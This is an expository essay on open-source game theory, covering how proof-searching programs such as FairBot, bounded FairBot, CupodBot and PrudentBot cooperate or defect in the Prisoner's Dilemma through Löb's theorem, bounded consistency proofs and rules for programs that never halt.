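By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if PA can prove it, then PA can prove P. PA can therefore prove □P → P only for the statements it already proves, although one might expect it to do so for every statement, since a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. As Levine points out, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it also proved 0 = 1.

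To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first plays C against the second, and B the statement that the second plays C against the first. Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, because each FairBot plays C if there is a proof that the other does.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
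4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem with A ∧ B as P.

There is therefore a proof that each FairBot plays C against the other, so both play C.

Lines 1 to 4 establish only what would happen if a proof existed, which follows from the code. They don't assume that either FairBot cooperates, so the argument isn't circular, even though each FairBot's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. A plain simulator can't finish until the simulation inside it finishes, but neither FairBot has to wait for the other, because a proof is a finite text that exists whether or not anyone runs either program.

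The same reasoning doesn't lead to (D, D), because a FairBot plays C when a proof of cooperation exists and D when one doesn't. Its code therefore justifies the step from "there is a proof that we cooperate" to "we cooperate", but not the corresponding step from a proof of defection to defection.

### Where the proof comes from

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement S that refers to itself. S means "if S has a proof, then P", and a technique like quining allows PA to express it. Suppose PA can prove □P → P. Then PA can reason as follows:

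1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then there is also a proof that S has a proof, because PA can check the first proof line by line.
3. S means "if S has a proof, then P", so these two proofs together give a proof of P.
4. If P has a proof, then P is true, by the assumption about P. So P is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if S has a proof, then P. This is exactly what S means, so PA has now proved S.
6. S therefore has a proof, and by line 5, P follows.

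Line 1 is only a temporary supposition, and line 5 removes it.

The essay *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes another route to cooperation, suggested by Andrew Critch, that uses Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P. Its proof doesn't need a self-referential statement. P implies □P → P, so □P implies □(□P → P), which implies P by the assumption. PA therefore proves □P → P, so it also proves □(□P → P), and P follows by the assumption. Two programs can use the lemma if each plays C when it can prove "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate".

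These arguments still hold if the two FairBots' source code differs by a space or is written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that the FairBots can also use different axioms, as long as both sets share enough for the Löb argument to work. One could add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other the axiom that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate. However, the FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe, because it would cooperate with an agent that plays C if PA is inconsistent and D otherwise. Since PA is consistent, that agent plays D.

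### Bounded FairBot

A limit on proof length turns FairBot into a program that always halts:

```
check every string of at most k symbols
if one is a proof that opponent_code plays C on my_code: play C
otherwise: play D
```

This is bounded FairBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell call DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). It meets the strictest standard of halting because it has finitely many strings to check and each check ends. It never runs its opponent's code, so it halts even against a program that loops forever.

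Bounded FairBot also halts against the defier. It plays C only if it proves that the defier plays C. But the defier would respond to C by playing D, so bounded FairBot would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. Bounded FairBot therefore plays D. The defier runs it, sees D and plays C, which gives bounded FairBot's owner 3. The limited search has missed a true statement, that the defier plays C. Such misses can't lead bounded FairBot to cooperate with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that would require proving a false statement.

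Bounded FairBot defects against a slow defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Delaying therefore doesn't help a defector here, although it does against a simulator that cooperates by default when its simulation doesn't finish.

If k is very small, bounded FairBot defects against everyone, because even the statement it has to prove is longer than k symbols. With a larger k, it cooperates with the program "play C". It is harder to work out what two copies do against each other, because each copy's search would have to find a proof about a search just like itself. An endless chain of proofs about proofs can't fit in k symbols, so one might expect both copies to find no proof and defect.

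### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2016) proved that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), gives the general result for proof systems with limited resources.

Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let P(k) be a statement that mentions k. Critch's theorem is that if the proof system can prove □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k above some number, then P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every large enough k.

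For two copies of bounded FairBot, P(k) is the statement "bounded FairBot with budget k plays C against a copy of itself". If this statement has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and plays C, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the code, so Critch's theorem applies. For k above the threshold, a short enough proof exists, so both copies play C.

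This pair is also a program equilibrium. If a player switches to a program that plays D against bounded FairBot, bounded FairBot plays D as well, and the player gets 0. Switching to a program that plays C can't earn more than 2, which the player already gets.

The budget k is part of bounded FairBot's code, so the theorem must cover a statement that changes with k. Raising the budget to fit a proof changes the statement to be proved and makes the proof longer, but only slightly. A number near a million takes 20 binary digits to write, and one near a billion takes 30, so k grows much faster than the space needed to write it.

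Suppose, for illustration, that with a budget of k symbols, the shortest proof takes 10,000 + 100 × (log₂ k)² symbols. With a budget of 10,000, the proof would need about 27,700 symbols, so both copies would defect. With a budget of 100,000, it would need about 37,600, so both would find it and cooperate. They would also cooperate with a budget of a million, since the proof would need only about 49,700.

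Two simulators with equal step budgets always time out, but a proof doesn't have to contain a record of the run it describes. The proof about bounded FairBot uses one general fact about the code, that the program will find a suitable proof if one exists, so it doesn't have to go through all the strings the program checks. Similarly, a general argument about counting proves that a program that counts to 1,001 and then plays C will cooperate, and the argument is barely longer if the program counts to a billion.

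### Different budgets

The two players don't have to choose the same budget. Suppose Row searches up to a million symbols and Column up to a billion. If there were a proof that both cooperate, somewhat shorter than a million symbols, both programs would find the proofs they need, so the Löb argument can use the smaller budget. The resulting proof has to mention both budgets, but each mention adds only a few dozen digits, so Column's larger budget hardly lengthens the proof that Row has to find.

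The argument fails if one budget is enormous. If Column's budget were a number with more than a million binary digits and no shorter description, Row couldn't write a statement about Column's program within a million symbols. Critch therefore gives each search a small extra allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. According to the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, any two budgets above a certain threshold then lead to cooperation.

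### What the theorem assumes about proofs

Löb's argument uses the fact that if PA proves S, it also proves that S has a proof. With a length limit, this second proof has to be short as well. Critch derived his theorem from four assumptions about the proof system. The first three are that the system can express every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and abbreviate long expressions. The fourth and strongest is that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can verify this with another proof whose length is at most proportional to n.

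Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced these assumptions with results about one specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D. They prove that the work needed to verify a proof grows at most as fast as a degree-16 polynomial in the proof's length, which is a weaker result than showing that it is proportional to the length. This bound is enough because the proofs that the Löb argument has to verify are only about as long as some power of log k, and k eventually exceeds the 16th power of that length.

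Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, whose core program verifies every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, working from the team's definitions and theorem statements. More than half of the lines are for the proof about the cost of verification. If Lean's core program is correct, it would have rejected any invalid proof the agents wrote. Apart from an existing library of logic, everything rests on ten definitions. A person still has to read these, because Lean can't check whether "program" or "proof length" means what its users intended.

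### How large the budget has to be

Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists, but nobody has calculated a budget large enough for two copies of bounded FairBot to cooperate. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, then tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The degree-16 bound is of little use for estimating the threshold. Even if the proof that needs verifying had only log₂ k symbols, the 16th power of its length would exceed k until k reached about 3.5 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, because the bound is only an upper limit on how fast the work of verification grows.

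Exhaustive search is impractical long before that point. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a proof about two programs would be much longer. Bounded FairBot halts within a fixed limit, but no physical computer could reach that limit. Duclaux and colleagues could not run their programs, so they proved theorems about what the programs do. Because checking a proof is quick, a program with a good method for finding proofs could do better than an exhaustive search, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the program finds the proof.

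In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) raised a different doubt about Critch's preprint. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of larger systems that contain additional numbers, each greater than every ordinary one. Stevens worried that the threshold might be one of these additional numbers, in which case no real program could have a large enough budget. The version that Duclaux and colleagues checked rules this out, because its threshold is an ordinary whole number.

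Levine also mentions "the repaired cooperation argument" in the open problem, but doesn't explain what was wrong with the original or how it was repaired. The repair may have addressed Stevens's objection, or the assumption that the computation needed for verification is proportional to length. But Duclaux and colleagues present their polynomial bound as a proof of something Critch had assumed, not as a correction of a mistake.

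Levine identifies a step that still needs work before anyone can calculate the threshold. Critch's proof compares how fast different functions of k grow. For a specific system and way of encoding proofs, someone has to show that these comparisons are provable in the system, not just true, because the Löb argument uses them inside a proof.

### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

Bounded FairBot defects unless it finds a reason to cooperate. A more generous program could cooperate unless it finds a reason to defect:

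```
check every string of at most k symbols
if one is a proof that opponent_code plays D on my_code: play D
otherwise: play C
```

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with "play C" and, if k is large enough, defects against "play D". For large k, two copies of CupodBot also defect against each other, even though both cooperate by default. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot defects against a copy of itself, each copy finds it and defects. Critch's theorem then applies just as it did to bounded FairBot, and it implies that such a proof exists for large k.

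Duclaux and colleagues list the following outcomes for large k, with the action of the program on the left first:

| | "play C" | "play D" | Bounded FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Two simulators with equal step budgets time out and play their default action, but two proof-searching programs with large budgets find the proof they are looking for and play the other action. Bounded FairBot, whose default is D, is therefore both safe and cooperative. Two CupodBots, whose default is C, both play D and get 0 each. This pair of CupodBots isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 2 by switching to "play C", or 3 by switching to bounded FairBot.

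A larger budget also makes the outcome worse for two CupodBots. If k is too small for any relevant proof, both cooperate. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, two CupodBots start defecting at exactly the budgets where two bounded FairBots start cooperating.

This follows from a symmetry between the two actions. The axioms require one of the symbols for C and D to stand for 0 and the other for 1, but they don't fix which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap exchanges bounded FairBot's code with CupodBot's.

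Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to settle what happens when bounded FairBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Bounded FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot plays C, and CupodBot looks for a proof that bounded FairBot plays D. Each statement becomes the other when the symbols are swapped, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would play D, and bounded FairBot would have proved the false statement that CupodBot plays C. Both searches therefore fail, so bounded FairBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets −1.

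The result holds for every k and doesn't need Löb's theorem, but it does depend on a proof system that treats the two actions alike. If the axioms fixed C as 0 and D as 1, a proof and its swapped version might differ slightly in length, and this argument would no longer show that the two searches succeed or fail together.

The wording of a program's condition can mislead its author in other ways. Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies your defection"), which looks for a proof of "if I play C, my opponent plays D", defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. In one of their examples, it cooperates with "play C", as its name suggests it should.

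Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, even though it seems to defect only in self-defence. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID plays D. Then "if I play C, my opponent plays D" is also provable, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. DIMCID finds that proof and plays D. So if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

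### Programs that are too opaque for proofs

All these programs have short code whose effects follow from a few rules, but many real programs don't. Levine gives the example of a trading program that outperforms human traders although its creators can't say what makes it profitable. If they can't explain its decisions, a short proof of what it will do seems unlikely. Bounded FairBot would then find no proof and defect, even if the trading program was going to cooperate.

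Simulation avoids this difficulty because a program can run code that nobody understands and copy the result, as long as that code halts. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the Löb argument and "less mind-bending". A player who expects to meet bounded FairBot, by contrast, has a reason to submit code that is easy to prove things about.

One reply to the objection is that a proof in these models stands in for a well-founded belief. An organisation that reads another's rules can have good reason to expect cooperation without writing out a formal proof. The Löb argument requires agents that believe the logical consequences of their beliefs and can recognise when they believe something. People and organisations have these abilities to some degree, so the argument may describe how they come to trust each other even though they never search for formal proofs.

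The reply works less well for beliefs that are only probable. Bounded FairBot is unexploitable because a sound system never proves anything false. An agent that wrongly expected cooperation from a defector 5% of the time would play C in those cases and lose 0.05 on average. Small doubts could also add up over the steps of the Löb argument.

Levine points to logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved. The method treats each statement as a stock whose price represents the agent's confidence in the statement, and sets prices so that no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. An agent could use the price of "my opponent plays C" while it is still looking for a proof. This gives the agent a reasonable degree of confidence, but it doesn't establish that two such agents would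 cooperate. Establishing that for bounded FairBot took a theorem about proofs.

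## Proving that another program's search has failed

A search through all proofs of at most k symbols always ends. Anyone can confirm that it succeeded by checking the proof it found, but a proof that it failed must rule out every string the search covered. Programs often act on such failures. Bounded FairBot, for example, plays D against "play D" because it finds no proof of cooperation. An opponent that has to prove this in advance needs a failure certificate, a proof that another program's bounded search finds nothing.

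### PrudentBot

The need for such proofs first arose with programs that have no budget. FairBot cooperates with "play C" and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that happens to stay mild. One can write down payoffs that make this a Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only with opponents that also defect against an unconditional defector:

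```
if PA proves that opponent_code plays C on my_code
and PA+1 proves that opponent_code plays D on the code of "play D": play C
otherwise: play D
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot is unexploitable because its first test is the same as FairBot's. The program "play C" fails PrudentBot's second test because it cooperates with "play D", so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

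The second test concerns a program that isn't in the game, but Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot needs something like it. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's action against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. PA proves the same about "play C", so the program must cooperate with "play C" as well. To treat the two opponents differently, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would defect against some program, and FairBot defects only when its search finds no proof.

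### Why the second test uses a stronger system

FairBot plays D against "play D" because PA has no proof that "play D" plays C. Two short arguments show that this is equivalent to the consistency of PA:

- PA proves that "play D" plays D. If PA also proved that it plays C, PA would contain a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, FairBot's search fails.
- A contradiction would allow PA to prove every statement, including that "play D" plays C. So if FairBot's search fails, PA is consistent.

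Both arguments work inside PA. PA could therefore prove that FairBot's search fails only if it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove the failure in a few lines. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies, because neither would pass the second test.

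With PA+1, the Löb argument that makes two FairBots cooperate also works for PrudentBot and FairBot. The argument requires PA to prove that FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test, which only checks whether PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against "play D". PA can't prove that FairBot defects, but it can prove that PA+1 has a proof of this, because checking a given proof is mechanical. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

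The same problem arises one level up. PrudentBot defects against "play C" because a search in PA+1 fails, and proving this takes PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Using a higher system for the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk, but no fixed level is enough for all of them. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs, WaitFairBot, in which program K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, but proving this takes a stronger system. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the lengthy proof, that any program of PrudentBot's general kind that defects against "play D" fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

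### A search that defeats itself

A limit on proof length removes Gödel's obstacle. A bounded search covers finitely many strings, so when it fails, PA can prove this by checking them one at a time. Every failed bounded search therefore has a failure certificate. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, a certificate that lists every string of up to k symbols would be longer than 50ᵏ symbols, so a program that searches only up to k symbols would never find it. Such a program can find a certificate for every failed search only if a much shorter one always exists.

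Duclaux and colleagues show that it doesn't, using a program they call AntiBot:

```
check every string of at most k symbols
if one is a proof that my_code plays D on my_code: play C
otherwise: play D
```

When AntiBot plays against a copy of itself, its action follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the search finds a proof that AntiBot plays D. AntiBot then plays C, so the proof system has proved something false, which a sound system can't do.
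2. The search therefore finds nothing, and AntiBot plays D.
3. The statement "AntiBot plays D against itself" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.

Suppose that whenever a search through proofs of at most k symbols failed, some proof of at most k symbols showed what the program does as a result. For AntiBot, such a proof would show that it plays D, and step 3 rules that proof out. Raising k doesn't help, because k is part of AntiBot's code, so changing it creates a new program to which the same argument applies.

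The three steps rely on the proof system never proving anything false, which a proof within that system can't assume. So although they take only a few lines, they aren't the short proof that step 3 rules out. PA+1 can prove AntiBot's action briefly, because the consistency of PA is enough for the argument.

### Two pairings that nobody can settle

AntiBot shows that some certificates don't fit. In other cases, nobody knows. Duclaux and colleagues consider CupodTrollBot, which defects only if its opponent is literally CupodBot, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection:

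```
check every string of at most k symbols
if one is a proof that opponent_code is the code of CupodBot: play D
otherwise: play C
```

Against bounded FairBot, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of something false. It finds none and plays C, whatever the budget. Bounded FairBot cooperates only if it can prove this within its own k symbols, and the proof has to establish that CupodTrollBot's search fails. There are two possibilities for large k:

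- If the proof doesn't fit, bounded FairBot plays D by default. The outcome is (D, C), so bounded FairBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets −1.
- If the proof fits, bounded FairBot finds it and plays C. The outcome is (C, C), and both get 2.

CupodTrollBot is a contrived opponent, but the same question arises with DBot, which runs its opponent on the code of "play D" and then does the opposite of what its opponent did. Against bounded FairBot, DBot runs the search to the end and cooperates because the search fails and bounded FairBot defects. To prove that DBot cooperates, bounded FairBot has to prove within k symbols that its own search against "play D" fails. The outcome is again (D, C) or (C, C), depending on whether it can.

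Critch and colleagues expected a similar difficulty when bounded FairBot meets CupodBot, where one program may be unable to prove that the other's search has failed. The symmetry between C and D settled that case without a certificate. It doesn't help here because neither CupodTrollBot nor DBot is bounded FairBot with the two actions swapped.

### How long a proof of consistency must be

Whether bounded FairBot can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates depends on how hard it is to prove that the proof system has no short contradiction. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

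Con(n), for an n slightly above k, would be enough to show that CupodTrollBot's search fails. There is a short proof that the codes of bounded FairBot and CupodBot differ. If CupodTrollBot found a proof that they were the same, combining the two proofs would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k.

Conversely, a proof that the search fails is almost a proof of consistency. If the system had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any statement, including that bounded FairBot is CupodBot. CupodTrollBot would find that proof, so if its search fails, no such contradiction exists. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if bounded FairBot finds the proof it needs, the system can prove Con(n) within about n symbols, where n is close to k. They call the question of whether such a short proof exists the bounded consistency problem,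 and as far as they know it is open.

The logician Harvey Friedman raised a related question in 1979. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Friedman showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least nᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, and asked whether a polynomial in n would be enough.

The lower bound comes from a statement that means "I have no proof of at most n symbols", which is what "AntiBot plays D" amounts to when k = n. This statement is true, so it has no proof of at most n symbols. If it did have one, the system could verify that proof using a number of symbols polynomial in n, and so prove the statement false, which would give a contradiction. If the verification took about n² symbols, Con(n²) would rule out this contradiction, and the statement would follow from Con(n²) by a short proof. Because any proof of the statement needs more than n symbols,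 a proof of Con(n²) must need about n symbols or more. Then ε would be 1/2, and a proof of Con(1,000,000) would have at least about 1,000 symbols.

Pudlák answered Friedman's question by proving a polynomial upper bound, which also holds for PA. A proof of at most n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for these formulas and show that every line of such a proof is true, so no line can be a contradiction. This argument takes far fewer symbols than checking every string.

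For certain theories with finitely many axioms, in a suitable proof system, the bounds are much closer together. Pudlák reports a lower bound proportional to n/(log n)² and an upper bound proportional to n. This result doesn't cover PA, which needs infinitely many axioms, and even bounds this close would not settle the games. Certificates of k/2 and 2k symbols both have lengths proportional to k, but only the first fits within k symbols. The answer may also depend on how one measures proof length, because Duclaux and colleagues write proofs as trees, which repeat a line each time a later step uses it, whereas Pudlák's proofs can refer back to the line.

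### Larger budgets and stronger systems

Bounded FairBot could avoid the question by searching further than CupodTrollBot. By Pudlák's upper bound, a polynomially larger budget should be enough to find a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both programs would then play C. But if two programs each have to prove that the other's search fails, they can't both have the larger budget. Lewis and Richardson made the same point about a predictor and an avoider who each need to calculate for longer than the other.

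Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with budgets cannot move to a stronger system and can only be given a larger budget. This holds in their model because every program searches for proofs in the same system. If players could choose their systems, a stronger one would help a great deal. Pudlák points out that a system that proves the full consistency of another can prove each Con(n) for it in about log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement. A bounded FairBot that searched in PA+1 could therefore prove that a CupodTrollBot using PA cooperates, and with a large enough k both would get 2.

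However, moving to PA+1 could make a program harder for others to predict. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes a conjecture of Pudlák's which implies that PA has no polynomial-length proofs that PA+1 is free of contradictions up to length n. If so, programs that use PA would need enormous budgets to prove that searches in PA+1 fail. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) draws a similar consequence for systems weaker than PA: if the conjectured lower bounds hold for such a system, any proof in it can rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Pudlák expects such claims to be extremely hard to prove, because they would imply P ≠ NP.

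### Results under both answers

Duclaux and colleagues examine all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's pairing with itself. They settle 69 for large k. The other nine depend on whether failure certificates fit, and all involve either bounded FairBot or CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I play C, my opponent plays C". Duclaux and colleagues prove the outcome of each of these nine pairings both when the certificate fits and when it doesn't. Their main results assume that it doesn't fit. They label this assumption a convention and repeat the analysis under the opposite one.

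Duclaux and colleagues also built a bounded PrudentBot, which was not part of the twelve. Barasz and colleagues had said that all their programs have bounded versions that work with suitable parameters, but Critch and colleagues were unsure whether known results in logic were enough to show this. The bounded PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues built uses the same system and the same budget for both tests, and its success depends heavily on certificates. The table gives outcomes for large k and lists the first program's action first.

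| Pairing | If certificates don't fit | If certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot, CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| Bounded FairBot, DBot | D, C | C, C |
| Bounded PrudentBot, bounded FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| Bounded PrudentBot, a copy of itself | D, D | C, C |
| Bounded PrudentBot, CupodBot | D, C | D, D |

If the certificates are too long to fit, bounded PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including copies of itself, just as a program that always defects would. If they fit, it cooperates with four of the fourteen. Using PA+1 for the second test, as in the original design, should restore its cooperation with bounded FairBot and with itself, because the certificates would then be short.

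When CupodBot meets CIMCIC, there are three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC finds the proof it is looking for, both play C. Otherwise, CIMCIC plays D. If CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC plays D, CupodBot also plays D and both get 0. If it can't, CupodBot plays C and gets −1. Critch and colleagues had left the same three outcomes open, and Duclaux and colleagues show that proving either search succeeds would require a short proof of consistency.

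The two assumptions can also lead to different results in a population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Of these programs, only bounded FairBot's pairings with DBot and with another simulating program, EBot, are undecided. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation when certificates didn't fit, compared with 959 when they did. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. Certificates that fit turn both undecided pairings into mutual cooperation, but this reduces bounded FairBot's payoff in each from 3 to 2, which may slow its spread among defectors.

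### Halting and being provable in time

CupodTrollBot halts on every input and always plays C against bounded FairBot. A simulator could run it to the end and copy the C. But CupodTrollBot's owner gets either 2 or −1 against bounded FairBot, depending on the length of a proof that doesn't affect what CupodTrollBot does. A program that halts always returns an action, but an opponent may still be unable to establish that action within its own budget.

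Replacing CupodTrollBot's search with a direct comparison of the two codes would avoid the problem. For large k, the new program would act as CupodTrollBot does against both bounded FairBot and CupodBot. A proof that it cooperates with bounded FairBot would only have to follow the comparison to the first character that differs. Bounded FairBot would find this proof once k was large enough, and both players would get 2.

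Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible if other programs can easily verify it. Bounded FairBot rewards only legible cooperation, and it also cooperates with programs that reward legible cooperation. Critch and colleagues don't determine the conditions under which a population containing such programs would evolve until every member rewards legible cooperation.

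## A program that threatens never to halt

The programs so far that ran forever did so as a side effect of how they made predictions. A program can also run forever on purpose, to punish its opponent. Suppose Row submits this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
run opponent_code on my_code until it returns an action
if the action is C: play D
otherwise: loop forever
```

If Column submits "play C", Row's program plays D in response. Row gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, and Column gets −1. Column would like to switch to a program that plays D, but Row's program would then never return an action. Whether Column gains by switching depends on what Column receives when that happens, and the payoff table has no entry for that case.

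One way to avoid the question is to allow only programs that halt against each other with probability one. Row's program simulates Column's and loops if the simulation returns D, so Column must submit a program that always plays C against Row's. Even a small probability of D would sometimes make Row's program loop. Column therefore can't earn more than −1 with any permitted program, Row can't improve on 3, and the pair counts as a program equilibrium. But −1 is below Column's minimax payoff of 0, which "play D" guarantees against any program that returns an action.

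Both players can make the same threat if their programs sometimes act without simulating each other. With probability ε, each program plays its part of some chosen outcome. Otherwise it simulates its opponent, plays its part if the opponent does too, and loops forever if not. Two such programs halt with probability one, but any deviation from the chosen outcome risks running forever, so the rule forbids it. Every pair of actions in every two-player game would then be an equilibrium outcome, however bad it was for either player.

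### What an endless run is worth

The alternative is to give endless runs a payoff. This table uses illustrative values to show what happens when Column considers switching from "play C" to "play D" against Row's program.

| Rule for endless runs | Column gets from "play C" | Column gets from "play D" | Is the original pair an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only programs that halt together are allowed | −1 | not allowed | yes |
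| Both players get 0 | −1 | 0 | no |
| Both players get −5 | −1 | −5 | yes |
| A player whose program loops gets −5, the other gets 0 | −1 | 0 | no |

Looping acts as a third action alongside C and D. If an endless run gives both players −5, Row can hold Column to −5 by looping, no matter what Column does, so Column's minimax payoff falls from 0 to −5. An equilibrium must give Column at least its minimax payoff, which no longer rules out an outcome of −1. Under the other two payoff rules, the program "play D" still guarantees Column at least 0, so the threat to loop fails.

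Row would also lose 5 by carrying out the threat. In an ordinary negotiation, Column might doubt that Row would go through with it, but here Row has already submitted the program.

Column could also play D only some of the time. If Column's program privately chooses D with probability 0.1, Row's simulation returns D in a tenth of games, which lowers Column's average payoff by 0.5. In the other games Row plays D, and Column gets −1 or occasionally 0. Column's overall average is −1.31, worse than the −1 it gets by always playing C. A milder penalty of −1.5 for an endless run would not be enough to deter Column. Always playing D would still be worse than always playing C, but playing D a quarter of the time would average about −0.94.

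The last rule in the table requires a referee to decide whose program is looping. When Column's program is "play D", only Row's program loops. But if Column's program loops, Row's program never finishes running it, so neither returns an action and both players lose 5. If both programs are plain simulators, each runs the other without finishing, and neither is more responsible for the loop.

Rubinstein's rule, under which a program that runs forever takes a default action, also defeats the threat. By playing D, Column gets 0 if Row's default is D and 3 if it is C.

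### Conditions that exclude the threat

Tennenholtz's loop-free language makes it impossible to write Row's program. It also excludes harmless programs that run their opponents, including the epsilon-grounded program.

Cooper and colleagues allow general programs and leave the outcome undefined if the programs don't halt against each other. On its own, this would permit the threat of never halting, so when they prove limits on what simulation can achieve, they also require that programs "halt output independently". This means that the programs must halt against each other with probability one, and must still do so if one player substitutes a program that halts on every input where the original halts.

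Row's threat violates this condition. "Play C" and "play D" both halt on every input, so Column may substitute one for the other, and Row's program then loops. The condition also restores the minimax payoff as a minimum, because a player can always substitute a program that secures it. Without the condition, the three pirates could sustain full cooperation by looping whenever they observed a defection.

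The condition allows a program to loop because its opponent loops, so it still permits programs that simulate their opponents. Cooper and colleagues prove that their correlated and uncorrelated epsilon-grounded programs meet it. Programs that halt on every input, such as bounded FairBot, meet it automatically.

Duclaux and colleagues instead fix a finite set of programs in advance. The set is mutually halting if every program in it returns an action against every program in it, including a copy of itself. The set must also contain "play C" and "play D". Row's program can't belong to such a set because it loops against "play D", and the plain simulator can't belong because it loops against its own copy.

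If the set of programs is finite and players may choose their programs at random, an equilibrium always exists, by John Nash's theorem about finite games. But the equilibrium only has to withstand deviations to other programs in the set, so adding a program may destroy it. There is also no single largest mutually halting set. The repaired simulator from earlier, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and simulates everyone else, forms a mutually halting set with "play C" and "play D". So does a version of it with an extra space in its code. But a set containing both versions isn't mutually halting, because they simulate each other forever.

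### Discounting by running time

Under all these conditions, a program that takes a billion years counts the same as one that answers at once. Fortnow allows any program but discounts the player's payoff for each step the program takes. A player whose program takes t steps receives δᵗ times the ordinary payoff, where δ is a number slightly below 1. Economists discount later payments in the same way.

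His rules also give 0 to a player whose program never returns a valid action, including one that runs forever. If the opponent's program does return one, the opponent gets the best payoff that action could have earned, discounted for the running time of the opponent's own program. This way, a player doesn't suffer when the other player's program never stops.

Fortnow requires that no payoff be negative. Discounting would shrink a loss such as −1, so a player facing one would do better with a slower program and best with one that never halts. His Prisoner's Dilemma adds 1 to every payoff used here, so mutual cooperation gives 3, mutual defection gives 1, and exploitation gives 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. Column then gets 0 by playing C against Row's threatening program. If Column switches to "play D", Row's program loops and Column gets almost 4, since the best payoff for D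 is 4, so the threat rewards Column instead of punishing it.

The rule also penalizes searches that never end. If FairBot's search has no limit, it runs forever against "play D". FairBot's owner then gets 0 and the defector gets almost 4, which is more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

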